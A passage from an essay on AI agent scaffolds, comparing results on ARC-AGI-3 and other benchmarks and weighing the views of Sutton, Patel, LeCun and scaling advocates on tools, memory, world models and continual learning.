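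Rodionov's comparison shows that a better model can outweigh a specialised scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort scored 77.3% in the stop-and-report scaffold, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.5 in the specialised one, at about a quarter of the token-based cost. Within each row, though, higher scores always came with higher costs, so Rodionov can't tell whether the specialised scaffold's procedures helped Codex use its information better or just made it do more reasoning.

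The restarts illustrate the difference between having information and using it. The description already included the rule that Codex should restart only after losing. Moving this rule into a script still raised the score in every row and closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap to the specialised scaffold.

Rodionov developed the stop-and-report instruction on ARC-AGI-3, but it also raised scores in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a set of hidden labyrinths. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, scores changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others.

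### Tools, memory, decomposition and goals

Scaffold studies disagree partly because the scaffolds they compare supply different things, which can include tools, memory, a way of breaking up the task (decomposition), and the goal itself. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games give a rough idea of how much some of these matter. It scored 13.3% in the official scaffold, 38.3% with better memory, and 89.6% in Rodionov's simplest scaffold, which also let it write files and run code. With specialised organisation, it scored 97.9%. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% under a two-hour limit, in a scaffold with a memory system and instructions for building a world model.

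These set-ups differed in other ways. For example, Rodionov's gave the model images as well as text and described the general objective. Still, the largest gains seem to come from general tools and memory, and smaller ones from a prescribed way of working.

That would explain METR's near tie. All four of its scaffolds gave the model what it needed to act and a record of its work, so they differed mainly in their prompts and how they broke down tasks. By contrast, switching from HAL's generalist to SWE-agent changes how the model reads and edits files. But more tools aren't always better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a case in which success rose from 80% to 100% when developers cut the tools from 15 to 2.

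Training can replace task decomposition more easily than it can replace tools. A reasoning model can break up a task in its chain of thought, and AutoScaffold showed that a model can keep some of the benefit of written hints after they are removed. But training can't let a model read a web page that its scaffold doesn't fetch.

A scaffold can also make a model that loses track of its goal look persistent by repeating the goal. Rodionov's script repeated it each time Codex stopped early. To tell whether the persistence comes from the model or the script, researchers would have to remove the reminders and check whether the agent still returns to its goal after an interruption. None of these scaffold comparisons includes that test.

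### Sutton, Patel and Oak Lab

Richard Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" many people cite in favour of scaling up language models, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they are a dead end (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*). He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and says predicting the next token isn't a goal because it doesn't change the world. In his view, language models learn what a person would say in a situation, while an agent needs to learn what will happen if it acts. He adds that once a language model is in use, it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, and its weights don't change when something unexpected happens.

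Patel replied that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. The group-relative update in DeepSeek's training, for example, has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Patel also pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is more like standard planning, where the rules are known, whereas in the real world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

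In a written reply that October, Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. He noted that AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, was already superhuman, although AlphaZero played better without learning from them. Human data may therefore become unnecessary at a large enough scale, but that would not mean it was a mistake to use it earlier.

Sutton's point about goals is right for plain text prediction, because the loss function has no term for outcomes. It is much weaker for reasoning models, whose training rewards outcomes. Astra's behavior on ARC-AGI-3 also undermines his distinction between mathematics and the empirical world, because Astra didn't know the rules, acted to discover them, and changed its programs when its predictions failed, with its weights fixed throughout.

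Sutton can reply that the games are tiny. He founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from that year, describes what they call the big world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents, so any model of it will be a severe approximation. An agent therefore has to keep adjusting its model to the part of the world it is in. People can't make these adjustments in advance with synthetic data, because someone would have to know which data was right.

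One of Rodionov's experiments gives this argument some support. He had agents solve seven tutorial mazes, with visible maps, before a hidden one. If a maze comes with a budget of $m$ actions and the agent solves it in $a$, its score is

$$100 \min\left\{1, \left(\frac{0.7m}{a}\right)^2\right\}$$

so using the whole budget earns 49 points. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's average score in all four comparisons, in one case from 66.7 to 58.2. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score in three of four, by at most 2.4 points. Having relevant experience in the record clearly doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from it, though the stronger model handled it better.

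Oak Lab wants the weights to keep changing. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network already knows. Sutton's first remedy is to give each weight $w_i$ its own step size $\alpha_i$:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

where $L$ is the current loss. The network would learn the step sizes too. Most would be tiny, so that a new example would change only a few weights and leave older knowledge alone. His second remedy, continual backprop, keeps adding units with fresh random weights, so that the network always has new material to learn with. Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, as Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology.

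In the Sequoia interview, Sutton's position is closer to Patel's than it was in 2025. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, provided the model can learn afterwards. Sutton and Javed still doubt that existing models can be the starting point. Their algorithms learn how to learn along with everything else, so Javed thinks developers would have to train a foundation model from scratch.

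Sutton also says there that nobody has yet learned a model and then planned with it. MuZero did this, and Javed narrows the claim to models with abstractions that the agent discovered for itself. The notation Astra devised for game mechanics is at least a partial counterexample to the narrower claim, even if it drew on much human writing.

Sutton also claimed in June 2026 that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Weng's experiment suggests a weaker version of this claim. Codex found good Breakout strategies when the game supplied the evaluation, but it might have done much worse if it had needed to judge its programs without running them.

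Sutton's view predicts that agents with frozen weights will stop improving at a job while people and continual learners keep getting better. If a frozen model used its notes to improve at an unfamiliar job for months, as quickly as a new employee, that would be strong evidence against his view. An Oak agent that overtook language models while using less data would support it. Early failures at Oak would be harder to interpret, since Javed expects performance to drop before it improves.

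### LeCun's modules

Yann LeCun shares Sutton's doubts about language models but wants more structure. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed an agent with separate modules. One turns observations into an internal state, a world model predicts how actions will change that state, and a cost module measures how undesirable each predicted state is. An actor then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

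$$\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t) \qquad \text{where } s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $f$ is the world model and $C$ is the cost. Gradient descent trains most of the modules, but designers fix the connections between them and hard-wire the basic part of the cost. This split between learned and designed parts is close to MuZero's, except that LeCun also wants people to specify the basic drives. In principle, a designer could redirect such an agent by changing $C$, much as a programmer could replace a goal in STRIPS. But a badly written cost would make the agent pursue the wrong outcome efficiently.

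LeCun's world model predicts abstract features instead of every pixel, because most details of a scene are unpredictable and irrelevant. In 2025, he and colleagues at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories it hadn't seen. For picking up and placing objects, the researchers supplied images of intermediate goals, so people still did some of the work of dividing the task into steps.

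He hasn't softened his view of language models. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* (2026) names him and Sutton among those who consider such models a dead end.

ARC-AGI-3 supports LeCun's view that explicit world models and search are useful, since Astra wrote its own. But it weakens his case for building them into the network, because nobody had to do that for Astra, and with the provider's memory it solved nearly all the games without a place to run code. Defenders of LeCun's design can point out that a clean grid is easy to describe in symbols, unlike a kitchen. Weng's remark about photographs supports this point.

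The clearest predictions of LeCun's view are therefore about the physical world. A modular agent should learn to handle unfamiliar objects from less data than a language model with general tools, and it should pursue a changed objective without retraining. If language-model agents did both equally well, there would be little reason to build the modules in. Success at more games or coding tasks wouldn't settle the question, because LeCun's main concern is the physical world, which text describes badly.

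### The case for continued scaling

People who favour continued scaling expect general models to acquire the planning they need from more training and more computation at run time. If they are right, performance in minimal scaffolds should keep rising, and hand-written procedures should add less and less. Much of the evidence fits the first prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 76.8%. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.43% to 62.7% within a few months, without the provider's memory features.

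It is less clear how much of this came from computation. Each new model also had different training data, algorithms and reinforcement-learning tasks, and people designed all of these, so comparing GPT-5.5 with Astra is a poor test of whether more compute or more design made the difference. Varying the reasoning effort of a single model is a cleaner test. In that test, extra computation helped a lot when memory was poor but hardly at all when it was good.

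The second prediction has mixed support. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three strong models on 36 long AI research tasks and found that the choice among three coding scaffolds changed the best-of-three score by at most 0.035 on any model. Starace found large gaps between scaffolds for a strong model, although with reasoning switched off. In Rodionov's experiment, the specialised scaffold's lead shrank in points but not as a share of the missing points.

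Gundlach and colleagues say future models may simply build the tools they need, but think it more likely that scaffolds will stay important or become more so. One reason is that companies can train a model inside its own scaffold, so the two improve together. Scaling would then continue to work, but a growing share of the result would depend on software that people designed.

A fair test would give a general scaffold and a specialised one the same token budget, on tasks too hard for either to score near perfectly, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. The case for scaling would be much weaker if the specialised scaffold kept its lead as models improved, or if the general scaffold's scores stopped rising with more compute. If the lead disappeared on both new tasks and familiar benchmarks, designers would have little reason to keep writing task-specific procedures.
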